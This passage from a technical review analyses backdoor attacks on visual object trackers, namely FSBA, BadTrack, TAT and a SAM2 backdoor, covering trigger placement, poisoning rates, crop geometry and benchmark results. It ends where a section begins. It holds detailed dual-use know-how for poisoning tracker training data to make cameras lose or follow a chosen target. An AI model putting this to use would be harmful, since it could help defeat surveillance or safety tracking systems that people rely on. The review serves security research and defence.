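FSBA does the least damage to SiamFC++ on GOT-10k with the trigger in the first frame. The AUC is still 35.82, and the class-averaged success rate at a threshold of 0.5 is 37.90 per cent, so the tracker covers its object reasonably well in more than a third of the frames. With the trigger in the first 10 per cent of frames, about ten frames in an average GOT-10k video, the success rate falls to 11.07 per cent.

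Li and colleagues also tested variations of the attack on SiamFC++ and OTB100. All four trigger patterns worked. With the standard pattern, precision fell from 84.01 per cent on clean video to 25.52 with the trigger in the first frame, and with one alternative it fell from 81.85 to 25.72. Enlarging the trigger, up to 4 per cent of the search region, made the attack stronger and hardly affected performance on clean video.

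More training data weakened the attack somewhat. Li and colleagues trained their main SiamFC++ model on two datasets, COCO and ImageNet VID. When they added GOT-10k and LaSOT, the AUC rose from 10.65 to 20.83 with the trigger in the first 10 per cent of the frames, and from 18.78 to 23.19 with the trigger in the first frame only. The model trained on all four datasets still failed badly on triggered video, and on clean video it scored 64.91, against 65.52 for a benign model trained on the same data. But the main results come from a model trained on less data than a commercial supplier might use, and a better-trained model could be harder to disable.

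### Would the buyer notice?

The victim can test the finished model on clean video before using it. Li and colleagues conclude that FSBA largely preserves performance on such video and is "fairly stealthy".

The backdoor lowers the AUC of SiamFC and SiamFC++ by only 1.1 to 2.9 points across the three benchmarks. A buyer who saw the backdoored SiamFC++ score 62.73 on OTB100, where a benign version scores 64.13, would have little reason to be suspicious.

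SiamRPN++, by contrast, loses 7.46 points on OTB100, 10.43 on LaSOT and 13.18 on GOT-10k. Huang and colleagues point out the GOT-10k result when they compare FSBA with their own attack, and add that the success rate at 0.5 drops by 14.74 points. Li and colleagues do not specify a value for their limit $\beta$, so their definition does not determine whether a drop of this size is acceptable.

A buyer would normally have only published scores to compare a model against, and how much those reveal depends on the benchmark. *SiamRPN++* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2018) reported an AUC of 49.6 per cent on LaSOT and 69.6 on OTB100 for the original tracker. In the backdoor experiments, the benign version scored 48.79 on LaSOT, less than a point below the published figure, while the backdoored version scored 38.36. A buyer who tested the backdoored version on LaSOT would find it more than eleven points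 below the published score and could reasonably reject it.

The comparison on OTB100 is less informative. The benign version scored 63.18, more than six points below the published result, because a limited computing budget meant training it on fewer datasets than the original. A buyer who saw the backdoored model's score of 55.72 might attribute the whole shortfall to limited training. A low score is a reason to look for another supplier, but it isn't enough to identify a backdoor.

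It is unclear why SiamRPN++ loses so much more performance on clean video than the other two trackers. FSBA disturbs features at several of the tracker's layers, which could explain some of the drop. But BOBA, which has no feature loss, lowers its clean-video score even more (by 14.64 points on LaSOT), so SiamRPN++ may be more sensitive to poisoned training in general. An attacker could avoid the problem by offering SiamFC++ instead.

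### How the tracker fails

FSBA never specifies a wrong answer. It makes triggered features different from clean ones and leaves the rest to the tracker, and the resulting errors vary. Li and colleagues describe five outcomes for SiamFC++ with the trigger in the first frame:

- The tracker follows a completely different object.
- The box swells until it is much larger than the target.
- The box shrinks until it is much smaller than the target.
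- The tracker follows the wrong object for a while and then returns to the right one.
- The attack fails, and the box looks like the benign model's.

They illustrate each outcome with a video but don't report how often each occurs. A box on the wrong object gives a false position, while a shrunken box can stay centred on the target and still be good enough to point a camera at it. But a shrunken box can also lead to further errors, because many Siamese trackers scale the next search region to the size of the last box. If the box around a 50-pixel object shrinks to 25 pixels, the next search region is about 100 pixels wide instead of 200, and the object can leave it more easily.

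Li and colleagues think the recoveries probably happen by luck, when the object moves back into the tracker's box. The tracker is still using the triggered template at that point, so the template must keep some of its ability to match the object despite the trigger, at least in those videos.

They also looked for the cause of the failures with Grad-CAM, which maps how strongly each part of an image influences a network's output. In their example, the target is a basketball player. The benign tracker's map is strongest on the player whether the trigger is in the template, the search region, both or neither. In the backdoored tracker, a trigger in only the template or only the search region shifts the strongest area away from the player. When both contain the trigger, the strongest area is the trigger itself.

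That last case might explain some of the shrunken boxes, since a tracker that responds mainly to a small patch in the middle of the target may well draw its box around the patch. Li and colleagues don't test this, and the maps come from a single example.

The attacker cannot choose how the tracker fails. Someone who only wants to escape a camera doesn't need that control, but someone who wants the tracker to follow a particular decoy does. Zhang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *TSBA*, object that earlier backdoors on trackers either are untargeted or require full control of the training. FSBA has both limitations.

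### The physical trial

In all the tests above, software pasted the trigger into the video files. Li and colleagues also printed the pattern, stuck it on an iPad and on a person, and recorded one video of each with a smartphone. They then ran the benign and the backdoored SiamFC++ on the recordings.

The backdoored tracker's boxes were much smaller than the true ones in both scenes, and by the end of the iPad video it was following the wrong object. Li and colleagues conclude that the attack "remains highly effective in physical-world environments". The recordings make it credible that the backdoor can respond to a printed pattern filmed by an ordinary camera, which Zhao and colleagues had not tried with their video classifiers. But Li and colleagues present only two recordings, with selected frames and no aggregate scores. They do not measure how distance, viewing angle or lighting changes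 the effect, so they cannot estimate how often the attack would work outside the laboratory.

The trial also differs from the digital tests in how long the trigger is visible. Li and colleagues present the trial as an attack through the first frame only, but a printed pattern stays on the object after that frame, so it presumably appeared in the search regions as well as in the template. In the basketball example, that combination drew the backdoored tracker to the patch itself. The same effect here would explain the undersized boxes in both recordings.

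## 2023: a backdoor planted through the training data alone

FSBA requires the attacker to run the training, but in 2023 Huang and colleagues showed that editing the training videos is enough to make a tracker lose its target. Their attack, BadTrack, is poison-only and untargeted. In its clean-label version, the attacker pastes a small chessboard near the object in a tenth of the training frames and changes nothing else. The tracker learns to treat the chessboard as background, so it tends to lose an object when the pattern later appears on it. On LaSOT, the AUC of a backdoored OSTrack fell from 68.85 per cent on clean video to 17.49 per cent when the pattern was present.

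### Where the labels come from

The training code uses the annotated box to label parts of each crop as target or background. For SiamRPN++, it generates many candidate boxes across the search region. Candidates that overlap the annotated box by more than a set threshold are positive examples, and the rest are negative. For OSTrack, the examples are the small square patches of the search region. Huang and colleagues count the patches in the middle, within the area of a template crop, as positive and the rest as negative.

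BadTrack puts the trigger where the training code will label it negative. A direct copy of BadNets would stamp the trigger on some training examples and change their labels to negative, which an attacker who only supplies data can't do.

### Three places to put the pattern

For a box of width $w$ and height $h$, SiamRPN++ crops a square template of side $a_z$ and a square search region of side $a_x$:

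$$a_z=\sqrt{\left(w+\tfrac{w+h}{2}\right)\left(h+\tfrac{w+h}{2}\right)},\qquad a_x=2a_z.$$

For a pedestrian in a box 80 pixels wide and 180 high, $a_z$ is √(210 × 310), or about 255 pixels, and $a_x$ is about 510. The effect of a trigger in a training frame depends on where it falls relative to these crops:

- **Outside the search region**, more than 255 pixels from the pedestrian's centre horizontally or vertically. The crop removes the trigger, and the network never receives it.
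- **On the pedestrian.** The trigger becomes part of the template, and most of the examples that contain it are positive. The network learns the pattern as a feature of the target, which is the opposite of what this attacker wants.
- **In the background of the search region.** The template stays clean, and every example that contains the trigger is negative.

BadTrack places its trigger in the background, where Huang and colleagues allow four positions: directly above, below, left and right of the object. Each position is halfway between the edge of the template crop and the edge of the search region. For the pedestrian, that is 191 pixels from the centre.

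The calculation uses the tracker's crop size, although the attacker is assumed not to know which tracker the victim will train. For many objects this makes little difference. OSTrack's template has a side of $2\sqrt{wh}$, which is 240 pixels for the pedestrian, and its search region is twice as wide, so a trigger 191 pixels from the centre falls in the background for both trackers. But for a very thin box of 20 × 200 pixels, the position calculated for SiamRPN++ lies outside OSTrack's search region, and the poisoned frame would have no effect.

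Gu, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Poison-Only and Targeted Backdoor Attack Against Visual Object Tracking*, paste the trigger onto the object, a position rejected in BadTrack. The tracker learns the trigger as part of the target and later follows it. The same patch can therefore repel or attract a tracker, depending on where it was placed in the training frames.

### Correct boxes and false boxes

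The version described so far is clean-label, because the box stays on the object. In the dirty-label version, the attacker pastes the trigger onto the centre of the object and moves the annotated box away by the distance that separates trigger and object in the clean-label version. For the pedestrian, the box would move 191 pixels, perhaps onto empty pavement. The training code would then label the pavement as the target and the pedestrian with the trigger as background.

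Zhao and colleagues had to optimise the trigger and weaken the videos' own features for their clean-label attack on classifiers. BadTrack does neither, even though a tracker can also reject grass or sky without the chessboard trigger. It probably works anyway because the chessboard appears in a tenth of all frames, next to every kind of object, and is almost always a negative example, which makes it a more consistent sign of background than almost anything else in the dataset.

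To activate the backdoor, Huang and colleagues leave the first frame clean and put the trigger in the centre of the target in every later frame. The attack is much weaker when fewer frames carry the trigger. In the clean-label version, the trigger is in the background during training but on the target when the backdoor is activated, whereas BadNets puts it in the same place both times.

### How large the trigger is

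BadTrack's trigger is a square whose side is 15 per cent of the square root of the box's area. On the 80 × 180 pedestrian, the side is 18 pixels (0.15 × 120). The trigger covers 2.25 per cent (0.15²) of a box of any size. SiamRPN++ shrinks the 510-pixel search region to 255 pixels before processing it, so the trigger is only about nine pixels wide when it reaches the network.

Huang and colleagues varied the size of the trigger on the test videos. Enlarging it beyond 15 per cent hurt the benign tracker and didn't always strengthen the attack. They suggest many candidate boxes or patches are then too small to contain the whole trigger. A trigger with a fixed side of ten pixels had little effect on the tracker.

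The choice of pattern made a large difference. The table gives SiamRPN++'s AUC on LaSOT, in per cent, after clean-label poisoning. The last column subtracts the loss that the same patch causes in a benign tracker.

| Pattern | Clean video | Triggered video | Drop due to the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 46.90 | 28.05 | 17.3 |
| Chessboard | 49.25 | 19.51 | 26.7 |
| Random colours | 47.67 | 9.13 | 33.6 |

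The coloured patch is the most effective trigger and also the easiest to notice when checking the dataset. Huang and colleagues acknowledged this trade-off and did not try to hide the trigger. Correct bounding boxes make the poisoned data less conspicuous, but anyone who looked at the images would find the same chessboard in one frame out of ten.

They also varied the poisoning rate from 2 to 30 per cent. Higher rates generally made the attack stronger, but rates above 20 per cent also began to lower the score on clean video. They point out that researchers sometimes download datasets from unofficial mirrors because the original site is slow or restricts access. Whoever runs such a mirror could poison a large share of one dataset. However, SiamRPN++ and OSTrack each train on four datasets in these experiments, so poisoning a tenth of one dataset would affect much less than a tenth of the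 training data.

### Results on the two trackers

All the main experiments use the chessboard and a poisoning rate of 10 per cent. The LaSOT columns give AUC and the GOT-10k columns give average overlap, both in per cent.

| Tracker | Training | LaSOT, clean | LaSOT, trigger | GOT-10k, clean | GOT-10k, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | Benign | 47.88 | 44.83 | 68.30 | 65.92 |
| | Clean-label | 49.25 | 19.51 | 67.61 | 40.52 |
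| | Dirty-label | 46.88 | 7.24 | 66.26 | 13.18 |
| OSTrack | Benign | 68.11 | 67.48 | 85.27 | 84.44 |
| | Clean-label | 68.85 | 17.49 | 85.99 | 35.45 |
| | Dirty-label | 68.11 | 67.78 | 86.09 | 85.44 |

Neither version lowers performance on clean video much. Some backdoored models even score slightly higher than the benign model, which suggests that differences of about a point are ordinary variation between training runs.

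Against SiamRPN++, the dirty-label attack, which uses false boxes, works better than the clean-label attack, which uses correct ones. The clean-label attack is only moderately effective on GOT-10k, where the tracker still has an average overlap of 40.52 per cent when the trigger is on its target. Against OSTrack, only the clean-label attack works. The dirty-label model loses 0.33 points on triggered LaSOT video, less than the 0.63 that the benign model loses.

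When the clean-label attack succeeds against OSTrack, the box usually leaves the object completely. If something similar is nearby, such as another racing car, the tracker tends to follow that. Sometimes the box covers only the half of the object without the trigger. The tracker usually stays on the target when the background is plain, because the object still resembles the template more than empty sky does. However, it loses a white fox on a white background. These cases fit well with the intended mechanism, in which the trigger makes the object look less like the target and the outcome depends on what else is in the search region.

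The GOT-10k results show the same all-or-nothing pattern. On triggered video, the backdoored OSTrack's overlap exceeds 0.5 in 36.96 per cent of frames and 0.75 in 35.71 per cent, so when it tracks the object at all, its box is nearly always tight.

### Why false boxes fail on OSTrack

Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to differences in how the two trackers process the image. They argue that a Siamese tracker evaluates each candidate box from local features, so a wrong label on that area has a strong effect. OSTrack learns from all the patches of the search region together, which they say makes it more robust to labelling errors.

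The evidence is a set of attention maps, which show how strongly the last attention layer weights each part of the frame. The trigger draws attention away from the object after clean-label poisoning, but not after dirty-label poisoning. The maps confirm that the dirty-label model never learned to respond to the trigger, but they don't show why. The false boxes might fail to affect a transformer for some other reason, such as its longer training or different datasets.

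Huang and colleagues ruled out one possible cause, OSTrack's step of discarding search patches that look like background, which might have affected how the tracker handles the trigger. They repeated the experiment on a version of OSTrack without this step and got much the same result. On LaSOT, the trigger lowered the AUC from 68.49 to 20.28 per cent after clean-label poisoning, but only from 68.14 to 67.88 per cent after dirty-label poisoning.

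BOBA, which leaves the box correct, did not separate the features of clean and triggered frames on SiamRPN++. The dirty-label version of BadTrack moves the box, which gives the regression branch a false label as well. In Huang and colleagues' plots of 100 frames from ten videos, the features of clean and triggered frames separate clearly after both versions of BadTrack, although the attacker never changed the loss function.

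### A benchmark that restarts the tracker

Huang and colleagues also tested SiamRPN++ on VOT2018, a benchmark that gives a lost tracker a new start. When the predicted box no longer overlaps the true one at all, the benchmark records a failure and restarts the tracker five frames later with the correct box. It reports three scores:

- *Accuracy* is the average overlap while the tracker is following its target. It leaves out the first ten frames after each restart.
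- *Robustness* measures how often the tracker fails, so lower is better.
- *Expected average overlap* (EAO) estimates, as *Beyond standard benchmarks* (2016) defines it, the average overlap that the tracker would achieve on a typical short video without restarts.

| Training | Video | Accuracy | Robustness | EAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | clean | 0.605 | 0.276 | 0.359 |
| | trigger | 0.568 | 0.281 | 0.334 |
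| Clean-label | clean | 0.602 | 0.272 | 0.368 |
| | trigger | 0.520 | 1.939 | 0.075 |
| Dirty-label | clean | 0.609 | 0.328 | 0.333 |
| | trigger | 0.478 | 7.698 | 0.014 |

The clean-label attack makes the tracker fail seven times as often and cuts its expected average overlap by about four fifths. Accuracy falls only from 0.602 to 0.520, so accuracy alone understates the attack's effect.

In a made-up example, one tracker follows its target through a 1,000-frame video with a constant overlap of 0.6. Another has the same overlap for 20 frames, then loses the target, and repeats this after every restart. Both have an accuracy of 0.6 because the benchmark ignores the frames in which the second tracker is lost. But the second tracker fails about 40 times, and without restarts its average overlap would be 0.6 × 20 / 1,000, or 0.012.

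The benchmark waits five frames before restarting a failed tracker because, as *A Novel Performance Evaluation Methodology for Single-Target Trackers* (2015) explains, a tracker that fails when something hides its target would probably fail again if it restarted at once. The benchmark also discards the next ten frames because a tracker scores unusually well just after receiving the true box. A trigger that stays on the target is still there after the five-frame wait, so the tracker can fail repeatedly. Later editions changed the procedure. According to *SOTVerse* (2022), VOT2020 allows restarts only at fixed points in the video, for example every 50 frames.

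Expected average overlap is the more relevant score for a camera with nobody to correct it. If an operator or a separate detector can put the box back on the target, the number of failures also matters because it indicates how often that would be necessary.

### The comparison with FSBA

Huang and colleagues compare dirty-label BadTrack with FSBA on SiamRPN++, the only tracker both groups tested, and conclude that BadTrack is better overall. They took FSBA's scores from the earlier paper, and those scores match FSBA's few-shot mode. In that mode, the trigger appears in the first 10 per cent of the frames, including the first frame, so the template contains the trigger. In BadTrack's tests, the template is clean and every later frame carries the trigger.

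| | FSBA | Dirty-label BadTrack |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the template | yes | no |
| Frames with the trigger | first 10% | all except the first |
| Share of a square target that it covers | about 16% | 2.25% |
| LaSOT, clean | 38.36 (benign 48.79) | 46.88 (benign 47.88) |
| LaSOT, trigger | 5.61 | 7.24 |
| GOT-10k, clean | 54.20 (benign 67.38) | 66.26 (benign 68.30) |
| GOT-10k, trigger | 16.63 | 13.18 |

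The scores on triggered video are similar, but they come from different tests. FSBA's test uses a larger patch and a corrupted template, while BadTrack's keeps the trigger on the target for the rest of the video after tracking begins. On an average LaSOT video, the trigger appears in about 250 frames for FSBA and about 2,500 for BadTrack. FSBA's main results apply to an object that already carries the patch when tracking begins, and BadTrack's apply to one that acquires it afterwards.

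The comparison on clean video is more reliable because it doesn't depend on where the trigger is placed at test time. BadTrack lowers SiamRPN++'s score on LaSOT by one point, while FSBA lowers it by more than ten. Part of that gap may come from the training data, because Huang and colleagues trained on a fourth dataset that Li and colleagues did not use.

Using the dirty-label version for the comparison also favours BadTrack. That version rivals FSBA, but it needs false boxes and fails on OSTrack. Clean-label BadTrack works on both trackers but is weaker on SiamRPN++, which still scores 19.51 per cent on LaSOT and 40.52 on GOT-10k, far above its scores on triggered video under FSBA. BadTrack's clearer advantage is that it needs no access to the training code.

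### The tracker that resisted

Colour changes and fine-tuning did not remove the backdoor, but the clean-label attack had little effect on one tracker, DiMP. The backdoored DiMP's AUC on LaSOT fell from 54.40 per cent on clean video to 49.56 with the trigger. The same patch lowered the benign DiMP's AUC by 0.63 points, so the backdoor accounts for about four points, compared with 51 for OSTrack.

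Huang and colleagues offer two reasons. One is *online learning*, meaning that DiMP continues to update its model of the target during tracking. If it successfully tracks the object through the first few triggered frames, it can use those frames, trigger included, as new examples of the target and so partly unlearn the link between the trigger and the background.

The other is how the training data is structured. DiMP takes several frames as input and doesn't divide them into a small template crop and a larger search region. BadTrack relies on that division, because it places the trigger outside the template crop but inside the search region. DiMP's crops are all the same size, so the trigger can also appear in the frames from which DiMP learns what the target looks like.

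The experiment can't separate these explanations, since DiMP differs from the other two trackers in both respects. Running the backdoored DiMP with its online updates switched off would help distinguish them. If the trigger then did much more damage, online learning would be the main protection. If the score barely changed, the backdoor probably never formed properly during training, and the crops would be the more likely reason.

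The resistance may also be specific to how BadTrack places the trigger. Zhang and colleagues put optimised triggers on both the object and a selected part of the background, and report that their poison-only attack also works on trackers that use information from several frames.

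## Whether the trigger must appear in one frame or in all of them

FSBA can make a tracker fail with a trigger in a single frame, but only if that frame is the first. BadTrack needs the trigger in nearly all the later frames, and the tracker often finds its target again once the trigger is gone. The requirements differ because FSBA's trigger gets into the template, which the tracker uses for the whole video, while BadTrack leaves the template clean and disturbs only the search regions in which the trigger appears.

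All of this concerns single-object trackers. Video classifiers may skip some frames, and multi-object trackers have their own rules for maintaining a track.

### The tests side by side

Li and colleagues call the attack *one-shot mode* when the trigger appears only in the first frame, and *few-shot mode* when it appears throughout an opening stretch of the video. They varied the length of that stretch from 0 to 20 per cent of the frames, in steps of five points, for all three of their trackers on OTB100 and GOT-10k. The trackers' performance fell steeply as the stretch grew. In most cases it was below 20 per cent when the trigger appeared in the first 5 per cent of the frames, or about five frames of an average GOT-10k video.

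Huang and colleagues ran two tests of clean-label BadTrack, using OSTrack and the long videos of LaSOT. In one, they put the trigger on the target for the first 100 to 1,000 frames after the template frame. In the other, they put it in every tenth frame, then every ninth, and so on down to every second frame. More triggered frames made the attack stronger in both tests, but even triggering 1,000 frames in a row or every second frame did much less damage than triggering every frame.

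The table compares these results with FSBA's on the same benchmark, using AUC in per cent. Huang and colleagues present their two tests only as charts, so the values for partial triggering are approximate.

| Attack and tracker | Frames with the trigger | Template | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSBA, SiamFC++ | none | clean | 49.25 |
| | first frame only | triggered | 16.39 |
| | first 10% | triggered | 5.56 |
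| Clean-label BadTrack, OSTrack | none | clean | 68.85 |
| | first 1,000 after the template frame | clean | roughly 40 or more |
| | every second frame | clean | roughly 40 or more |
| | all after the template frame | clean | 17.49 |

BadTrack's partial results are close to what one would expect if the trigger did harm only while it was visible. If OSTrack scored 17.49 on the half of the frames with the trigger and 68.85 on the rest, the average would be about 43. With the trigger in 1,000 frames of a 2,500-frame video, it would be about 48. If OSTrack never recovered the target after losing it, the score with 1,000 triggered frames would be much nearer to 17.

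Huang and colleagues also say that the tracker will probably lose its target while the trigger is present and will probably find it again once the trigger disappears, as long as the target is still inside the search region. They describe the attack's overall effect as proportional to the number of triggered frames, wherever those frames fall in the video. They ran these tests only with the clean-label attack on OSTrack, so SiamRPN++ might recover less often.

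### What the trigger does in the first frame

The tracker receives the target's true box in the first frame, so its search region in the second frame is in the right place. In FSBA's one-shot mode, that region contains no trigger, so the trigger can affect the second frame only through the template. The corruption lasts as long as the tracker keeps that template.

"One frame" in FSBA's results therefore means the first frame, not any frame. Neither mode tests a clean template with a trigger in a single later frame. The attention maps for the basketball player suggest that this would disturb the tracker while the trigger was visible, because a trigger in the search region alone also shifted the strongest attention away from him. With a clean template, the tracker could then recover in the next frame, as OSTrack often does under BadTrack. This is an inference from how the trackers work, and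 Li and colleagues did not measure it.

Disturbing the template alone is not enough to defeat a tracker. *Cooling-Shrinking Attack* (2020) reports that adversarial noise damaged SiamRPN++ less when added only to the template than when added only to the search regions. It explains that very faint noise in the first template can hardly mislead the tracker. A benign SiamFC also keeps most of its precision when FSBA's patch is in its template, so the patch is so damaging there only because of the backdoor.

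### The explanation from Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues explain this more generally by treating tracking as a first-order Markov process, in which each state depends only on the one before it. They argue that the more strongly a trigger disturbs one frame, the longer the effect should last in the following frames, and the fewer triggered frames the attacker should need. FSBA doesn't train for this directly, because the training code works with separate frames instead of whole videos. Li and colleagues consider it sufficient to increase the distance between clean and triggered features.

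To test this, they trained SiamFC at several poisoning rates and measured its precision on OTB100, in per cent. The last column shows the feature loss, the distance between clean and triggered features.

| Poisoning rate | Clean video | Trigger in first frame | Trigger in first 10% of frames | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79.23 | 72.43 | 74.03 | 0.39 |
| 2% | 79.31 | 63.83 | 55.61 | 0.51 |
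| 4% | 78.95 | 31.31 | 19.35 | 1.04 |
| 6% | 75.77 | 19.21 | 10.95 | 1.69 |
| 8% | 77.68 | 12.54 | 9.64 | 4.27 |
| 10% | 75.98 | 11.06 | 7.92 | 8.46 |

As the poisoning rate rises from 0 to 10 per cent, the feature distance grows from 0.39 to 8.46, and precision with the trigger in the first frame falls from 72.43 to 11.06. Most of that drop, almost 45 points, occurs between 2 and 6 per cent poisoning. From 6 to 10 per cent, the feature distance grows fivefold, but precision drops by only another eight points because the tracker has already failed on most frames.

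These results are good evidence that a larger change in the features makes a first-frame trigger more damaging. They don't show whether the damage persists because each predicted position depends on the previous one or because the template stays corrupted. The feature distance sums the changes in the template and the search region, so the experiment strengthens both at once. Every triggered test also has the trigger in the first frame, and precision is averaged over the video, so it doesn't measure how long one disturbance lasts.

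The Markov description also doesn't quite fit the trackers in the experiment. In it, Li and colleagues say that the tracker generates both the template and the search region from the previous frame. Elsewhere they say that most trackers keep the template from the first frame, and they define their attack modes accordingly. With a fixed template, the result in frame 500 depends directly on frame 1 as well as on the position from frame 499.

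The two explanations are compatible, because a corrupted template could cause the first errors and the misplaced search regions could then make them harder to correct. Replacing the corrupted template with a clean one after 50 frames, without moving the box, could separate the effects. If the tracker then found a target still in its search region, the template must have been preventing recovery. If it stayed lost because the target was outside the region, the position errors would be responsible.

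The table gives a rough idea of how much triggered search regions add to the effect of a triggered template. Extending the trigger from the first frame to the first tenth of the video lowers precision by another 12 points at 4 per cent poisoning, but by only three points at 10 per cent. The extra frames mattered more for SiamFC++ on GOT-10k.

### When a loss becomes lasting

With a clean template, recovery depends on whether the target is still in the search region. In a made-up example, a stationary square target is 50 pixels wide and the search region is four times as wide, or 200 pixels. The tracker's box starts exactly on the target. While the trigger is visible, the box stays the same size but drifts five pixels to the right in every frame.

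| Triggered frames in a row | Distance from box to target | Overlap (IoU) | Part of the target in the next search region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 px | 0.33 | all |
| 10 | 50 px | 0 | all |
| 15 | 75 px | 0 | all, touching the edge |
| 20 | 100 px | 0 | half |
| 25 | 125 px | 0 | none |

After ten frames, the box no longer overlaps the target and a benchmark would count the tracker as lost. But the whole target stays in the search region up to frame 15, so the tracker could still return to it if the trigger disappeared. From frame 25, the search region contains no part of the target. At 25 frames per second, that is one second after the drift began. From then on, the tracker can recover only by luck or with outside help.

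The limit comes sooner if the target moves away from the box. If the target moves left at five pixels per frame while the box drifts right, the distance between them grows by ten pixels per frame, and the target is completely outside the region after 13 frames.

A backdoored tracker might also jump to a new position in one frame, but that position is normally inside the current search region, at most 100 pixels from the centre horizontally and vertically in this example. If the box was on the target before the jump, at least a quarter of a stationary target will still be in the next search region. If the next frame is clean, the tracker may return to the target, which may be why BadTrack is so much weaker when every second frame is clean. Two triggered frames in a row could move the search region off the target entirely.

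Huang and colleagues' results suggest that real failures are often less orderly than this. Their charts suggest that OSTrack often recovered after hundreds of triggered frames, which would be rare if it steadily moved away from every triggered target. In some of the illustrated failures, the box stayed on the half of the target without the trigger, so the whole target was still well within the next search region.

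Under FSBA, the tracker can fail to recognise a target that is in the search region, because it is comparing the target with a corrupted template. If an operator redraws the box after the trigger has gone, the tracker gets a clean template, which should end a first-frame attack. Under BadTrack, redrawing the box while the trigger is still on the target could have a different effect, because the new template would contain the trigger. Neither paper tests the effect of redrawing the box.

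### Trackers that update the template or keep a memory

The main results for both attacks come from trackers that keep their first template. A tracker that updates its template could replace a corrupted one with a clean one, which should weaken FSBA's first-frame attack. It could also store a triggered frame and keep using it after the trigger has gone, which would make a later trigger more damaging. BadTrack was largely ineffective against DiMP, which updates its model of the target while tracking, but this may instead be due to how DiMP crops its training frames.

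More recent evidence comes from SAM2, a model that outlines an object in each frame of a video. The user marks the object in the first frame with a *prompt*, which can be a point, a box or a complete outline called a mask. SAM2 stores features from past frames in a *memory bank* and uses them to find the object in the current frame.

*Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes BadVSFM, an attack in which someone who controls SAM2's training makes it return an empty mask when the trigger appears. The attacker first trains the image encoder to give triggered frames distinctive features, then trains the mask decoder to output an empty mask for those features. The trigger is in every frame of the triggered test videos, so the results don't show whether one frame would be enough.

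Results on SAM2 suggest that correct information from the first frame can weaken the attack. With a solid-coloured patch as the trigger and 5 per cent of the data poisoned, SAM2 returned an empty mask in 93.0 per cent of frames on the DAVIS benchmark after a point prompt, 92.2 per cent after a box prompt and 48.3 per cent after a mask prompt. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the exact outline the mask supplies.

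*Distractors are the Real Enemy* (Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues, 2026) tested SAM2.1, a later version of SAM2, with adversarial noise added to either the first frame or every frame. Without noise, the model scored 0.836 for tracking quality, where higher is better. The table gives its score under each attack, for three limits on how much the noise may change a pixel value.

| Noise limit | Noise in every frame | Noise in the first frame only |
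|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.562 | 0.076 |
| 8/255 | 0.420 | 0.069 |
| 16/255 | 0.390 | 0.046 |

First-frame noise did far more damage than every-frame noise at every limit, and it mostly made the model report that the target was absent. In the every-frame test, a single noise pattern had to work on all frames of a video, while in the first-frame test the attacker could tailor the noise to one frame, so the difference doesn't mean that clean later frames help the attacker. The result does show that a disturbance in the first frame can persist through an otherwise clean video even when the model keeps storing new frames.

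Better memory management gave only partial protection. Gebremedhin and colleagues repeated the tests on five variants of SAM2.1, several of which are more selective about what they store in memory. First-frame noise was again the stronger attack on all five. The most resistant variant, DAM4SAM, has a memory designed to handle objects that resemble the target, but its performance still fell sharply.

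*Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) reports that attacking SAM2's first frame has only a limited effect, which seems to contradict this. However, that experiment tested whether noise computed on the first frame also works when added to all subsequent frames. *Temporally-Transferable Perturbations* (2020) uses "one-shot" in a similar sense, for noise that the attacker computes once from the template and adds to every later search region, whereas in FSBA the term means that the trigger appears only once.

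*Vanish into Thin Air* also disturbed the features of past frames in SAM2's memory bank, which noticeably worsened the output for the current frame. A backdoor trigger in the middle of a video might therefore enter the memory and keep degrading the output after it disappears, which it can't do through OSTrack's fixed template. This is an inference, because the noise in these experiments was optimised against the model, while a backdoor trigger is a fixed pattern that the model learned in training. How long the damage lasted would probably depend on how long the memory kept the triggered frame. SAM2 reuses the first-frame prompt throughout the video, so the first frame may remain the most useful one to an attacker.

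## 2023 to 2026: steering the tracker to a chosen place

FSBA and BadTrack, which is planted through the training data alone, make a tracker lose its target, but the attacker cannot choose where the box goes next. Later attacks gave the attacker that control. In *TAT* (2023), Cheng, Wu and colleagues trained trackers to leave their target and follow the trigger. In 2025, Gu and colleagues achieved similar control by altering only the training data, and could also make the box grow or shrink. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues introduced TSBA, which also alters only the training data, and tested it on a wider range of trackers.

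### Why a chosen error is harder to cause

An attacker can make a single-object tracker fail just by lowering the target's score until something else scores higher. Redirecting the tracker requires more, because the attacker has to make one chosen place score higher than the target and everything else in the search region.

The design of a Siamese tracker makes it hard to steer. The tracker scores locations by their similarity to the template, and a small pattern on a wall looks nothing like a template that shows a pedestrian. It also applies a window that favours the centre of the search region, where the target usually is, so the pattern has to outscore the target by a clear margin in each frame. A tracker that has lost its target tends to stay lost without further effort from the attacker, but a tracker that leaves the attacker's chosen path for a few frames may never return to it.

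The extra effort can be worthwhile because, as *Temporally-Transferable Perturbations* points out, a false but plausible track is harder to detect. An operator may notice a box that grows to fill the frame but miss one that moves at walking pace beside the person it should be following. In a multi-object tracker, the comparable result is an identity number that passes from one person to another.

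### A trigger in both crops

TAT is a training-controlled attack in which the attacker puts a trigger in both the template and the search region, so that the tracker can match them. *Towards Reliable Visual Object Tracking* (Cheng, 2023), a doctoral thesis at Kyushu University, gives the fullest account.

For these training samples the attacker also falsifies the score map. The false map $\hat{M}$ is 1 in the cell where the trigger lies and 0 everywhere else, including on the real target. The horizontal index of that cell is

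$$u = \text{round}\left(\left(s-\frac{W_z}{4}\right)\cdot\frac{W_m}{W_x-\frac{W_z}{2}}\right),$$

where $s$ is the trigger's horizontal position in the search region, and $W_z$, $W_x$ and $W_m$ are the widths of the template, the search region and the map. The vertical index follows in the same way. With SiamRPN++'s usual widths of 127, 255 and 25, a trigger 40 pixels to the right of the centre has $s = 167.5$, which gives cell 18. The real target, in the middle, is about five cells away.

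Cheng's trigger is not a chessboard. The attacker cuts a 64 × 64 pixel piece $I$ out of the crop, passes it through a generator network $g$, and blends the result with the original:

$$\tilde{I} = (1-\mu)\,I + \mu\, g(I).$$

The blending weight $\mu$ is 0.2 for SiamRPN++ and SiamFC++ and 0.1 for STARK, a transformer-based tracker, so the trigger is faint. It also differs from picture to picture. The trigger is large, covering about 6 per cent of the search region and a quarter of the template in SiamRPN++'s crops. Cheng concedes that a person can still see it.

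### Making the two triggers match

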